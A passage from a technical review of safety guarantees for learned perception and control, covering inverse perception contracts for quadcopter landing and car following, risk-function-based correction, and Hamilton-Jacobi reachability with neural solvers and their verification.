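error ≤ (average hinge loss on the training data, capped at 1 per example) + (12K/α)·√(m/N) + ε.

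The middle term is needed because the same examples are used to fit the network and to measure its error. The Hoeffding bound for forward contracts has no such term. Sun and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, the true error gets as close as desired to the training loss, but they acknowledge that a larger network increases the middle term.

For the paper's own network, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, since an error rate can never exceed 1. The network takes 15 inputs and has hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons, for about 10,900 parameters in total. With N = 5,000, the square root is about 1.48 and the middle term is about 17.7K/α. An ellipsoid tight enough for the landing task extends at most 7.5 cm from its centre in any direction. Moving its centre therefore changes s at a rate of at least 13 per metre, and some of the network's parameters move the centre directly.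 If the network works in metres, K is at least 13 and the middle term is at least 230 for α = 1. A smaller α makes this term larger, and a larger α raises the hinge loss enough to keep the total above 1. Reducing the middle term to 0.01 would take more than two trillion examples.

Bounds of this type are often very loose for neural networks, so the problem is not specific to the quadcopter study. It does mean the argument for the contract depends on test flights.

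### Landing the quadcopter

The perception module in these flights uses a standard computer vision program rather than a trained network. The program works out the position, relative to the camera, of an ArUco marker on the pad, a square pattern similar to a QR code. The software then uses the motion capture data to convert this to a position in the room. The camera and the motion capture system are not synchronised, so the quadcopter has usually moved between the two measurements, which is the main source of error. Only the contract is learned, but the training method treats the perception module as a black box and would work the same way for a trained network.

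The team trained on readings from flights along planned paths at varied positions and speeds. They expressed all quantities relative to the camera, so the contract still works if the camera's mounting angle changes. One evaluation takes about three milliseconds on the small onboard computer.

To test the contract, they flew the quadcopter by hand until it had made about 300 measurements, and found an error of 0.19%. One miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so the published rate must come from a larger count. Even with only one miss in 300 independent measurements, the true error could be as high as 1.6% at 95% confidence, and measurements from the same flight are not independent.

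They then repeated the test with larger camera buffers, which make the image lag further behind. The training data came from a buffer size of 1. At sizes 2 to 5, the error rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the ellipsoids are tight, since oversized ones would have absorbed the additional lag. That seems right, but it also means the contract breaks easily. The buffer size is not an input to the network, so the ellipsoids presumably stayed about as small as before while the readings got worse, and nothing in the output would have alerted a monitor.

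To land, the quadcopter must shut off its motors within 5 cm of the pad's position along each horizontal axis and no more than 5 cm above it. After each reading, the software checks whether the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm. If it does, the quadcopter flies to the horizontal centre of the ellipsoid, at the height of its highest point, and shuts off its motors there. As long as the pad is in the ellipsoid, this position meets the landing requirement. If the ellipsoid is too large, the quadcopter flies toward its centre but stops at the surface, because the pad could be anywhere inside, and takes another reading.

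The landing check reverses the usual order of monitoring, because the quadcopter may shut off its motors only once that is acceptable for every pad position in the set. Until then, it keeps taking camera readings. It can wait because it can hover, whereas a car at motorway speed has to act on the reading it has.

With the learned contract, the quadcopter landed safely at all ten randomly chosen pad locations. The baseline used the same procedure with an ellipsoid of 0.1 mm around the reading, so it always accepted the first measurement, and it failed nine times out of ten. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The baseline is also weak. Its failures show that first readings are poor, but a fixed rule such as "always look again from close up while hovering" might have done as well as the learned ellipsoids, and the team did not try one. They also note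 that their procedure is not guaranteed to converge, since a new measurement may be no better than the last.

### Rare states and average error

An inverse contract with a low error can still leave out the states that matter most, because its error is an average over the data. Suppose the car is approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s and the camera reading is 45 m. In 99% of such readings the weather is clear and the true distance is between 41 and 50 m. In the other 1% there is fog and the true distance is about 35 m. A learned interval of 41 to 50 m has an error of 1% for this reading, but it leaves out the only case in which the car has to brake at once. The volume penalty favours this interval over one of 35 to 50 m, because the latter is two thirds longer.

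The preimage of a forward contract has less of this weakness. If the contract conforms at 35 m in fog, then 35 m belongs to M⁻¹(45), no matter how rarely the car drives in fog. A designer who learns the backward map directly could compensate by adding more dangerous states to the training data, or by measuring the error separately for dangerous and harmless states. Sun and colleagues report a single overall rate for each buffer size.

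### Sampling the states behind a reading

Miao and colleagues posted their paper in September 2026, but an earlier draft with the same theorem and results was online by September 2024. They learn the preimage with a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one value for each weight and gives one answer per input. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight, in this case a bell curve. Every query draws new weights, so repeated queries with the same reading give different answers. The team queries the network N times with the reading y and uses the resulting states as the preimage:

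M⁻¹(y) = {x₁, x₂, …, x_N}.

The network also estimates the environment, which helps during training but is not used in the control decision. The researchers never build the forward contract M. Conformance here means that the true state is in the learned set.

The data consist of 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, recorded while a safe controller drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 weather conditions on three types of road. Training used 80% of the pairs, and validation used the rest. A safe controller rarely takes the car close to the edge of its lane, so the data probably contain few examples of the states where conformance matters most.

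The choice of network raises another doubt, which the paper does not discuss. The network's answers differ because its weights are uncertain, and more data generally reduces that uncertainty. But if a car 35 m away in fog and a car 45 m away in clear air produce the same reading, the two cases remain indistinguishable however much data there is. The answers could then cluster around an average of the two distances and leave out the dangerous one. An ellipsoid trained to contain the true value does not shrink in this way, because every miss adds to its loss.

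### Acting on the riskiest state

Given a set of possible states, a car braking in a straight line should brake as if the obstacle were at the shortest distance in the set. Miao and colleagues generalise this idea with a risk function.

The method starts from an invariant set R and a controller g that keeps the car in R as long as perception is perfect. A risk function J assigns each state a non-negative number, with higher numbers for riskier states. For any two safe states x₁ and x₂ with J(x₁) ≥ J(x₂), a command that takes x₁ into R also takes x₂ into R.

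After each reading, the correction module picks the state x̂ with the highest risk from M⁻¹(y) ∩ R. The controller then receives the reading that a perfect perception module would have given in that state, so the command is u = g(h*(x̂)). The theorem covers a system that starts in R. If the true state is always in M⁻¹(y) and J is a risk function for R, the system stays in R. The proof takes four steps:

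1. Suppose the true state x(t) is in R. By conformance, it is also in M⁻¹(y). The intersection M⁻¹(y) ∩ R is therefore not empty, and x̂ exists.
2. Since x̂ is in R, and g is safe with perfect perception, the command u would take x̂ into R.
3. Since x̂ has the highest risk in a set that includes x(t), J(x̂) ≥ J(x(t)).
4. By the property of J, the command u also takes x(t) into R. So x(t+1) is in R, and the argument starts again.

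The method does not have to identify the true state among the possible ones. It raises no alarm, and according to its equations it replaces every reading, including harmless ones. An alarm would most naturally be raised when M⁻¹(y) ∩ R is empty, because the method then has no state to act on.

The module ignores all possible states outside R because no command is guaranteed to keep the car safe once it is in one of them. If an error has gone undetected and the car is already in one of those states, the controller acts as if the situation were less dangerous than it is.

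### Car following in fog and rain

Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The scenarios combine three roads (a left curve, a right curve and a straight lane), six weather conditions and three steering controllers. Five of the weather conditions involve fog and rain at decreasing levels, and the sixth is a clear sky. The researchers found the five bad conditions by searching for weather that makes the perception module fail, so the results do not indicate how often a car would fail in ordinary fog.

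With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With YOLO and LaneNet alone, it completed only the nine under a clear sky. In the other 45 it either left its lane or hit the car ahead. With the correction module, it completed the nine clear ones and 33 of the other 45 (73%).

The logs of the remaining 12 all show the true state outside the learned preimage at times, and the researchers attribute the failures to this. On test data from scenarios that the network had not seen in training, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

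That explanation is probably incomplete. At 91.2% conformance, many of the 33 successful runs probably also contained misses of the true state, even if misses cluster. If so, something else must explain why some runs failed and others succeeded. The results suggest that it is the steering controller. The table shows how many of the five bad-weather scenarios the car failed to complete safely even with the correction.

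| Steering controller | Left curve | Right curve | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (steers toward a point ahead on the path) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Stanley (steers by heading error and lane offset) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All three controllers used the same perception module and the same learned preimage, but one had nine of the 12 failures and another had none. Worse weather did not always lead to more failures. The second-worst condition led to one and the third-worst to four. The controllers may differ because some steer the car into states that the preimage covers poorly, or because some recover more easily from a few bad commands. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations. They also count lane departures and collisions together, so they don't show which kind of accident the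 correction prevents.

With the correction, the car took only 2.8% longer on average in the 33 recovered scenarios than it did with perfect perception. Miao and colleagues use completion time to measure how strongly the module intervenes, because steering commands are hard to compare across runs that drift apart in time. The measure is coarse, and evidently does not reflect how much the possible states vary with the weather. With the kinematic controller on the left curve, the increase is 3.2% in all six weather conditions, including the clear sky. The average increase over the nine clear-sky scenarios, where the car needed no correction, is 2.6%, almost the same as in fog. Completion time also misses brief interventions. In a clear-sky run that the researchers plotted, the module produced one burst of strong steering, at a point where the road began to curve more and the preimage was wide.

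### From samples to a region

The theorem requires the true state to be in M⁻¹(y), which is a finite list of samples. Position, speed and heading vary continuously, so the probability that the true state exactly equals a sample is zero, and conformance, read literally, always fails. The plots show the learned preimage of the distance to the car ahead as a continuous band, so the 91.2% figure presumably counts how often the true state lies within such a band, although the selection rule picks from the samples.

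The gap matters in the braking example. Suppose the states behind a reading of 45 m are spread evenly between 34.6 and 50 m. The car must brake now if the true distance is below 35.3 m, but each sample has only about a 5% chance of falling in that range. With 20 samples, the chance that none does is almost 40%. The riskiest sample is then beyond the threshold, and the car does not brake even if the obstacle is 34.7 m away. With 100 samples, the chance falls to about 1%.

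Engineers can close the gap by expanding the samples into a region, but how far they must expand them depends on how densely the samples cover the true set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study this problem for the set of states a system can reach in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, and the same geometry applies here. Samples can account for 99% of the probability and still miss a thin or remote part of the true set. Placing a sample within a distance r of every point in the set requires a number of samples that grows in proportion to (1/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. They prove that no estimator based on independent samples can avoid this growth in the worst case. With the time horizon set to zero, which leaves only the covering problem, their lower bound for a resolution of one twentieth of the set's radius at 95% confidence is about 1,150 samples for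 three variables and 11.5 million for seven.

The error also depends on the shape of the enlargement. A ball around each sample adds an error no larger than the ball's radius. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all samples, is simpler, but it includes everything between them. For example, if the samples form two separate groups because an obstacle is either on the left or on the right, the hull also contains every position in between.

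The proof needs less than full coverage, because step 4 works as long as x̂ is in R and at least as risky as the true state. If the samples follow the same distribution as the true states behind the reading, the true state is equally likely to take any place when it and the samples are ranked by risk. With N samples in R, the chance that it is riskier than all of them is therefore 1/(N + 1), for any number of state variables. For 100 samples, this is just under 1%. At ten readings per second, the risk would still be underestimated roughly every ten seconds, and these underestimates occur when the true state is at the dangerous end of the set. The calculation also assumes a well-calibrated network, which a conformance of 91.2% does not establish. Still, it suggests that a modest region around the samples, extended in the direction of higher risk, would be far more practical than covering the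 whole set.

### States on both sides of the lane

The theorem's other premise, the risk function, is a more serious problem. Miao and colleagues illustrate it with the car's distance from the centre of the lane. They note that if a car at the edge stays in R while accelerating straight ahead, so does a car in the centre doing the same, but this example leaves out steering.

A car can shift sideways by up to 0.3 m in one time step and has to stay within 1.6 m of the centre line. In heavy fog, a reading is compatible with the car being 1.5 m to the left of the line or 1.4 m to the right. The left position is farther from the centre, so the risk function selects it, and the controller steers 0.3 m to the right. If the car is actually on the right, it ends up 1.7 m from the centre and leaves R. This violates the definition of a risk function, which does not allow a command that keeps the riskier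 state safe to endanger the less risky one.

This does little damage when the uncertainty is small. If the possible offsets range from 10 cm on one side to 10 cm on the other, the controller makes only a tiny correction. It becomes a problem when the set reaches toward both edges, as a preimage built for fog may well do. The riskiest state could then also switch sides from one reading to the next, making the car swerve back and forth.

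A different function J would not solve the problem. Let U(x) be the set of commands that take state x into R. The definition requires U(x₁) to be contained in U(x₂) whenever J(x₁) ≥ J(x₂). J gives every state a number, so for any two safe states, one command set must contain the other. If R has a riskiest state, some command keeps that state in R, and by the definition the same command keeps every other state in R. The car could then stay in R by repeating that command forever, without using its camera. For straight-line braking, full braking is such a command. But no single steering angle will bring back both a car drifting to the left and one drifting to the right. If R contains both states, it has no risk function, and the theorem does not apply.

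Miao and colleagues compare their risk function to monotonic safety, which Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*. The original version avoids the two-sided problem by using a partial order, which leaves some pairs of states unranked. In one example, a water tank must neither run dry nor overflow. Levels in each half of the tank become safer toward the middle, but the order does not compare levels in different halves. The order also ranks states by their probability of staying safe, which does not guarantee that the same action is safe in both of the states being compared.

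Even this weaker claim has exceptions. Cleaveland and colleagues construct a case in which a car 13 m from an obstacle is safer than one 14 m away. The car travels at 11 m/s and decides once per second, so it has to detect the obstacle on the first attempt. Its chance of doing so is 35% at 13 m and 30% at 14 m. They treat monotonic safety as a heuristic that an engineer proposes and then checks, and in their experiments it held in most states.

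### The risk function in the car experiment

For the CARLA scenarios, Miao and colleagues used a risk function equal to the largest of three terms: 0.4 divided by the distance left before the car reaches the edge of the lane, 0.4 divided by the distance left before it hits the car ahead, and 0.2 divided by the angle left before it is perpendicular to the lane. They chose the weights by trial, aiming to satisfy the definition.

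As printed, the formula measures the distance to only one edge of the lane. It would rate a car about to cross the opposite edge as almost risk-free, so the actual code presumably uses the absolute offset. If so, the function has the two-sided problem.

Its weights also mean that, if the formula uses metres, the distance to the car ahead does not affect which state the module selects until a collision is almost certain. In a lane four metres wide, the lane term is at least 0.2, even for a car exactly in the centre, and the collision term exceeds 0.2 only when less than two metres remain. If the samples include one state with the lead car 10 m away and another with the lead car 30 m away but a slightly larger lane offset, the module selects the second, which does not prompt the controller to brake.

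The function gives the two speeds no weight. A car that is 35 m from a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s² must brake immediately at 20 m/s, but at 10 m/s it needs only 8.3 m to stop. If everything else is equal, the function gives both states the same risk, although coasting is safe only at 10 m/s.

The car completed 33 more scenarios with the correction than before, but the theorem cannot be the reason, since neither of its premises held. The correction may have helped mainly by replacing wild readings with plausible states, which any reasonable filter would also do. Comparing the correction with the average of the samples, or with a randomly chosen sample, would show how much the risk function contributes.

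### What a repair would need

The simplest repair is to apply the risk condition within each set M⁻¹(y) ∩ R separately. The proof only compares x̂ with the true state, and both belong to this set for the current reading y, so J only needs to rank the states within it correctly. If all the possible states are on the left side of the lane, with similar headings and speeds, distance from the centre may be a good measure of risk.

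When the possible states lie on both sides, the controller needs one command that is safe for all of them, so the condition becomes

⋂ U(x) ≠ ∅, over all x in M⁻¹(y) ∩ R.

If the intersection contains a command, that command keeps the true state in R, and the controller does not need a risk function. In the example with offsets of 1.5 m to the left and 1.4 m to the right, driving straight on is such a command. Control that is robust to bounded estimation error works on this principle. A partial order can still save computation. If the states on each side can be reliably ranked by risk, the controller only needs to check the riskiest state on each side.

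Sometimes no single command is safe for all the possible states. Suppose the car's heading carries it another 0.25 m outward in the next time step, whichever side it is on. From 1.5 m on the left, it must then steer at least 0.15 m to the right, and from 1.4 m on the right, at least 0.05 m to the left. Each state has a safe command, so both may belong to R, but the controller can't select the safe one without information about which side the car is on. An alarm at this point is too late to guarantee safety.

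To rule this out, the controller has to avoid such readings in advance, for instance by slowing down while the set of possible states is still manageable. The invariant set R does not capture this requirement, because it only requires a safe command for each individual state. A sufficient condition would have to apply to sets of possible states, which are much harder to enumerate than individual states. Each set that can arise would need one command that is safe for all its members, and every set that can arise after that command would need the same property.

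Even with these repairs, the proof requires R itself, and Miao and colleagues only approximated it with a reachability tool. If the computed R includes states from which no command can prevent a violation, the selected x̂ may be one of them, and the second step of the proof fails even if the preimage conforms perfectly.

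## Two aircraft on a collision course: computing the states that lead to a violation

Reachability tools such as the one Miao and colleagues used for their car compute B_best, the set of states from which no command can prevent a violation. The states outside B_best can serve as the invariant set R. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is among the most flexible methods for this. As Bansal and colleagues point out, it works for general nonlinear dynamics, allows for disturbances and can represent sets of any shape.

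### The two-aircraft problem

Researchers often test reachability methods on a collision problem called Air3D, because its solution is known almost exactly. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use a small version. An evader and a pursuer both fly at v = 0.75 m/s, can turn at up to 3 radians per second, and collide if they come within r = 0.25 m of each other. Only their relative position and heading matter, so the state has three variables: the pursuer's position ahead of the evader (x₁) and to its side (x₂), and the difference in heading (x₃). With ω_e and ω_p for the turn rates of evader and pursuer, the dynamics are

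dx₁/dt = −v + v cos x₃ + ω_e x₂,

dx₂/dt = v sin x₃ − ω_e x₁,

dx₃/dt = ω_p − ω_e.

Whether the evader is safe depends on the pursuer's relative position and heading as well as its distance. If the pursuer is 0.3 m directly behind and both fly in the same direction, the evader can stay safe by flying straight, because the pursuer is no faster. If the pursuer is 0.3 m directly ahead and flying toward the evader, they approach each other at 1.5 m/s and cover the 5 cm left before a collision in about 0.03 seconds. The evader can turn only about six degrees in that time, so it cannot avoid the collision.

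### The value function

The calculation starts with the signed distance to the unsafe set,

l(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − r,

which is positive outside the unsafe set, zero on its edge and negative inside. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest signed distance that occurs between time t and the end of the horizon T, if the evader steers to make this number as large as possible and the pursuer steers to make it as small as possible. With u for the evader's command and w for the pursuer's,

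V(x, t) = inf over w, sup over u, of the smallest l(x(τ)) for t ≤ τ ≤ T.

The tube is then B_best = {x : V(x, 0) ≤ 0}. A value of 0.1 means the evader can stay at least 10 cm beyond the collision distance whatever the pursuer does. The pursuer may react instantly to the evader's current turn but cannot foresee later ones. Bansal and colleagues explain that this advantage makes sense even if w represents wind, which does not react to the evader, because one of the possible gusts will be the worst for the chosen command.

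Nobody can try out every pair of manoeuvres. Instead, solvers use an equation that V satisfies at every state and time, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

H(x, t) = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the aircraft move. Where ∂V/∂t + H is zero, the closest approach still lies ahead, and V stays constant as long as both sides steer optimally. Where l − V is zero, the aircraft are at their closest now. V can never exceed l, because the smallest distance from now on can't be larger than the present distance. Without the l − V term, the solution would describe the reachable set instead of the reachable tube. The solver starts at time T, where V equals l, and works backward.

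For the two aircraft, the maximum and minimum have a simple form because the turn rates enter the dynamics linearly. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the partial derivatives of V and ω̄ for the maximum turn rate,

H = v[p₁(cos x₃ − 1) + p₂ sin x₃] + ω̄|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − ω̄|p₃|.

The evader contributes the positive ω̄ term and the pursuer the negative one. (*DeepReach* prints the two signs reversed, presumably a misprint, since its results match the known solution.) Each aircraft turns at its full rate, and the derivatives of V determine the direction, so the calculation also gives the evasive command. Gupta and colleagues compute B_now, which requires no maximum over u because the controller fixes u.

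### Checking the equation on the braking car

The car approaching an obstacle is simple enough to check by hand. Its state consists of the distance d and the speed v, and it can brake at any rate u between 0 and a. The dynamics are dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = −u, and the signed distance is l = d. Under full braking the car needs v²/(2a) to stop, which suggests

V = d − v²/(2a).

The derivatives of V are 1 with respect to d and −v/a with respect to v, so ∇V · f = −v + (v/a)u. This is largest at u = a, where it equals zero. With a horizon long enough for the car to stop, V does not depend on time, so the first term in the variational inequality is zero. The second term, l − V = v²/(2a), is never negative, so the minimum of the two is zero, as required. At 20 m/s and a = 6 m/s², V is at most zero for distances up to 33.3 m, the same tube as before.

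A disturbance enlarges the tube. If a wet road can reduce full braking to 5 m/s², the minimum over w occurs at that rate, so V becomes d − v²/10 and the tube at 20 m/s extends to 40 m.

A monitor can apply the alarm rule by checking whether the smallest value of V over M⁻¹(y) is zero or less, which happens exactly when M⁻¹(y) meets the tube. For a reading of 45 m at 20 m/s, this value is 1.3 m, as before. If the speed could be anything up to 21 m/s, it drops to −2.1 m, and braking may already be too late. Unlike the risk function in the car-following study, V takes speed into account, but it does not solve the problem of states on both sides of the lane.

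### The cost of a grid

For most systems nobody can guess V, so solvers compute it on a grid. With 100 points per state variable and 8 bytes per value, a grid for n variables takes 8 × 100ⁿ bytes.

| State variables | Example | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | two aircraft in relative coordinates | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | aircraft landing by camera | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | racing drone | 8 × 10²⁴ bytes |

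Computing time grows at least as fast, since the solver visits every point at every time step. A coarser grid helps only a little. With ten points per variable, the drone's grid still needs 8 terabytes, and position points spanning 100 m would be about 11 m apart, too coarse for flying through a gate. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five variables, and mention attempts with seven on very coarse grids that quickly accumulated numerical errors. The limit has barely changed since then, as *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes grid methods as accurate for systems with typically fewer than six dimensions and intractable above that.

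### What nonlinear dynamics add

The states that lead to a violation can sometimes be computed even in high dimensions. Suppose the next state is Ax + b and the unsafe set is a polytope, a region with flat sides described by the inequalities Cx ≤ c. The states that land in it then satisfy CAx ≤ c − Cb. This set also has flat sides and needs no more inequalities than the unsafe set, so a program can store it as a short list of inequalities instead of a grid. Methods that exploit such structure have handled linear systems with a very large number of variables.

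A nonlinear map can bend the set or break it apart. Suppose a robot moves 2 m in each step in the direction of its heading, and the unsafe set is a long strip between 1 and 1.5 m to its left. The robot ends its step in the strip if 2 sin θ is between 1 and 1.5, which is true for headings θ from 30 to about 49 degrees and from about 131 to 150 degrees. The strip is convex, but its preimage has two separate pieces. After several steps there may be many pieces, and no short list of flat sides describes them. A convex region around the pieces would, like the convex hull of separate samples, also contain the states between them, which here are the headings from about 49 to 131 degrees.

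Tubes can be curved even when the dynamics are linear. For the fully braking car, the states that reach the obstacle after exactly t seconds satisfy d − vt + at²/2 ≤ 0, and for each t this set has a straight edge. The tube is the union of these sets over all t, and its edge is the parabola d = v²/(2a). In Air3D, the sines and cosines in the dynamics add to the curvature. Its tube is non-convex, and the surface has creases where V has no gradient. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) notes that points without a gradient cause numerical errors even in high-order grid solvers.

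### Undecidable cases

For some classes of systems, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of the problem correctly in finite time. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved this in the 1990s for systems with three or more state variables whose state moves at a constant velocity within each of several flat-sided regions. With two variables, the same problem is decidable. For systems that move in discrete steps, Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed that two variables are enough to make reachability undecidable if the map is piecewise linear. The proofs use the digits of the state variables as a computer's memory, so that the system reaches the target exactly when the computer's program halts.

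These theorems are about exact answers for every system in the class, with no limit on time, so they do not rule out an answer for a particular aircraft. Storing a program's memory in the digits of a position also takes unlimited precision, which any gust of wind would destroy. For Air3D with a horizon of one second, a solver with a known error bound and a fine enough grid can classify every state except those where V is exactly zero. The proof that DaRePC terminates needs a safety margin for a similar reason. The practical obstacle for aircraft and cars is therefore the size of the grid.

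### Splitting the system

Splitting a system into subsystems can avoid the need for a large grid. If a system with ten variables separates into two subsystems with four variables each and one with two, the three grids together need 1.6 gigabytes instead of 800 billion gigabytes. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that splits certain nonlinear systems without adding approximation error, even if the subsystems share some states and controls. It produced reachable sets and tubes for quadrotor models with six and ten variables.

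Timing makes tubes harder to split than sets. A drone hits a box-shaped obstacle only if its x and y coordinates are both within the obstacle's range at the same moment. The tube for x contains the states from which x enters its range at some time, and the tube for y does the same for y. Their intersection is an outer approximation, because it contains every dangerous state but also states from which the drone crosses the two ranges at different times. Another approximate method treats some of the shared states as disturbances. If the designer lets the disturbance work against the controller, this method also can only make the tube larger.

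Splitting the problem by pairs of vehicles, by contrast, can miss unsafe states. For three aircraft, engineers commonly compute a tube for each pair and take the union. Bansal and Tomlin point out that this misses conflicts between all three, because the manoeuvre that lets an evader escape the pursuer may lead to a collision with another evader. The union is then only an inner approximation of the three-aircraft tube.

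### DeepReach

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate of V. Training requires no examples of correct values. The program draws 65,000 random states, substitutes the network's output and its derivatives into the variational inequality, and adjusts the network to bring the left side closer to zero. A second part of the loss compares the output with l at time T, which is necessary because a constant function can also satisfy the inequality's first term. Training begins at T and gradually moves to earlier times, so that correct values spread backward.

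The loss depends on the gradient of V, which common networks represent poorly. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so the gradient of a network built from them is constant on each of many small regions. Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions instead. Networks that used ReLU or either of two other standard functions had about ten times the error on Air3D.

| Problem | State variables | Training time | Mean squared error |
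|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours | 0.00019 |
| The same two aircraft, separate coordinates | 6 | 17 hours | 0.00021 |
| Two evaders and one pursuer | 9 | 20 hours | not reported |
| Two cars passing a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours | not reported |

An error of 0.00019 corresponds to a typical deviation of 1.4 cm, compared with a collision distance of 25 cm. The learned tube for three variables differed from the grid solution by 0.43% in volume. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the six-variable problem is the three-variable one in different coordinates, so that result is less impressive than it looks. For nine and ten variables there was no reference solution, so the evidence consists of a few simulated scenarios. In one of them, the pursuer started in the region that the pairwise tubes had missed and forced the two evaders to collide.

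*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids the gradient of V by working in discrete time, and reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. Speed is also a problem, because a robot in unfamiliar surroundings keeps discovering new obstacles, each of which changes the unsafe set, and solving the equation again every time takes too long. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, instead trains networks in advance to turn the robot's current observation into a safety function. Some of these networks learn only the difference l − V, which is constrained to be non-negative. This ensures that states inside a detected obstacle count as unsafe whatever errors the network makes, but those errors can still make a state outside the obstacle count as safe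 when the robot can no longer stop in time.

### Why a good fit is not a guarantee

A learned approximation of V can have a small average error and still have the wrong sign at states near the edge of the tube. Suppose a network has learned V̂ = d − v²/13 for the braking car, as if the car could brake at 6.5 m/s² instead of 6. At 20 m/s, the edge of the tube is then at 30.8 m under V̂ instead of 33.3 m. A car 32 m from the obstacle appears to have 1.2 m to spare, but even under full braking it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

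The variational inequality does reveal the error. Under full braking, ∇V̂ · f should be zero but is −v/13, which is −1.5 m/s at the start. Over the 3.3 seconds the car takes to stop, this adds up to the 2.6 m error in V̂. More generally, if the left side of the inequality stays within ε of zero at every state, V̂ is wrong by at most ε times the length of the horizon. But training only makes the left side small on average over the states the program sampled.

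CARe therefore establishes a formal bound ε over the entire domain and uses this bound to derive both an outer and an inner approximation of the tube. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network so that its errors are always on the safe side. Its solution never exceeds the true value function and is at most ε times the horizon below it, so its tube contains the true tube.

### Correcting the tube by sampling

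Checking a learned value function is often easier than computing a correct one. The network's gradient defines a controller, which a program can simulate from any starting state. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) look for states whose learned value V̂ indicates safety but from which this controller fails. They define the shift δ as the highest V̂ among all states whose simulated run ends in a violation, and count only states with V̂ > δ as safe.

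Every controller, including the learned one, fails from a state in the true tube. The state's V̂ is therefore at most δ, and the corrected set excludes it. In the car example with speeds up to 20 m/s, δ is 2.6 m, which moves the edge at 20 m/s to 33.3 m, the correct position. The shift is the same everywhere, so the edge at 10 m/s moves from 7.7 to 10.3 m, although 8.3 m would have been enough.

Finding δ exactly would require checking every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate it. The program draws N states with V̂ above the current estimate, simulates them, raises the estimate to the highest V̂ among the failures, and repeats until a whole batch passes. If

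N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 75,683 states, regardless of the number of variables. The program usually needed three or four rounds.

The correction was close to zero for a well-trained network with three variables. In a nine-variable problem where three cars avoid one another, it removed 26% of the states that the network had rated as safe. A check of a million new samples from the remaining states found five violations, well below the permitted 1,000.

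A single badly misjudged state can determine δ and so remove a large region from the safe set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some samples to fail and calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. In the problem with three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, but made the permitted share of unsafe states 26 times as large. They also retrained the network on the simulation results. For a rocket that must land without entering no-go zones, the original network left no usable safe set at 99.99%, while the retrained one gave a safe volume of 0.19.

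They also prove that split conformal prediction, a common way of calibrating machine learning models, gives the same bound. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the conformal version to correct its learned value functions, and calls the uncorrected safe set only a candidate.

The fraction ε is a share of the safe set's volume, and a vehicle does not visit that volume evenly. If 0.1% of the set is unsafe and that unsafe part lies entirely in a boundary layer that makes up 1% of the volume, then one in ten states in the layer is unsafe, and the layer is where the monitor has to make its decisions.

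Neither of Lin and Bansal's studies includes a disturbance, and both papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Their three cars all cooperate, whereas the two-aircraft problem has an adversary. With an adversary, one simulation per state is not enough, because an aircraft that evades the simulated pursuer from that state may still collide with a better pursuer.

### Proving the safe set

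A proof for every state does not require an exact V. It is enough to find a set C of states, defined by the sign of a network's output, that meets two conditions for a fixed backup controller:

- every state in C satisfies the safety requirement;
- from every state in C, the backup controller takes the system to another state in C.

C is then an invariant set, and its complement is an outer approximation of the tube, even if the network is poorly trained. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024) introduced a framework that trains such networks and verifies them with an exhaustive solver. The framework succeeded on all nine tasks of its benchmark.

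The solver is slow, and each time it finds a violation, training has to resume. Yang's framework therefore searches for violations beforehand by following gradients from individual states, but this explores only small neighbourhoods. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (October 2026), Clement, Pierro and colleagues sample the whole state space and train decision trees to outline the regions where either condition fails. These regions are a preimage of the network. Computing them exactly is intractable, so the trees approximate them with boxes. The program draws new training examples from these boxes, and the exhaustive solver still makes the final check.

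| Task | State variables | Safe states covered, gradient search | Safe states covered, boxes | Time, gradient search | Time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
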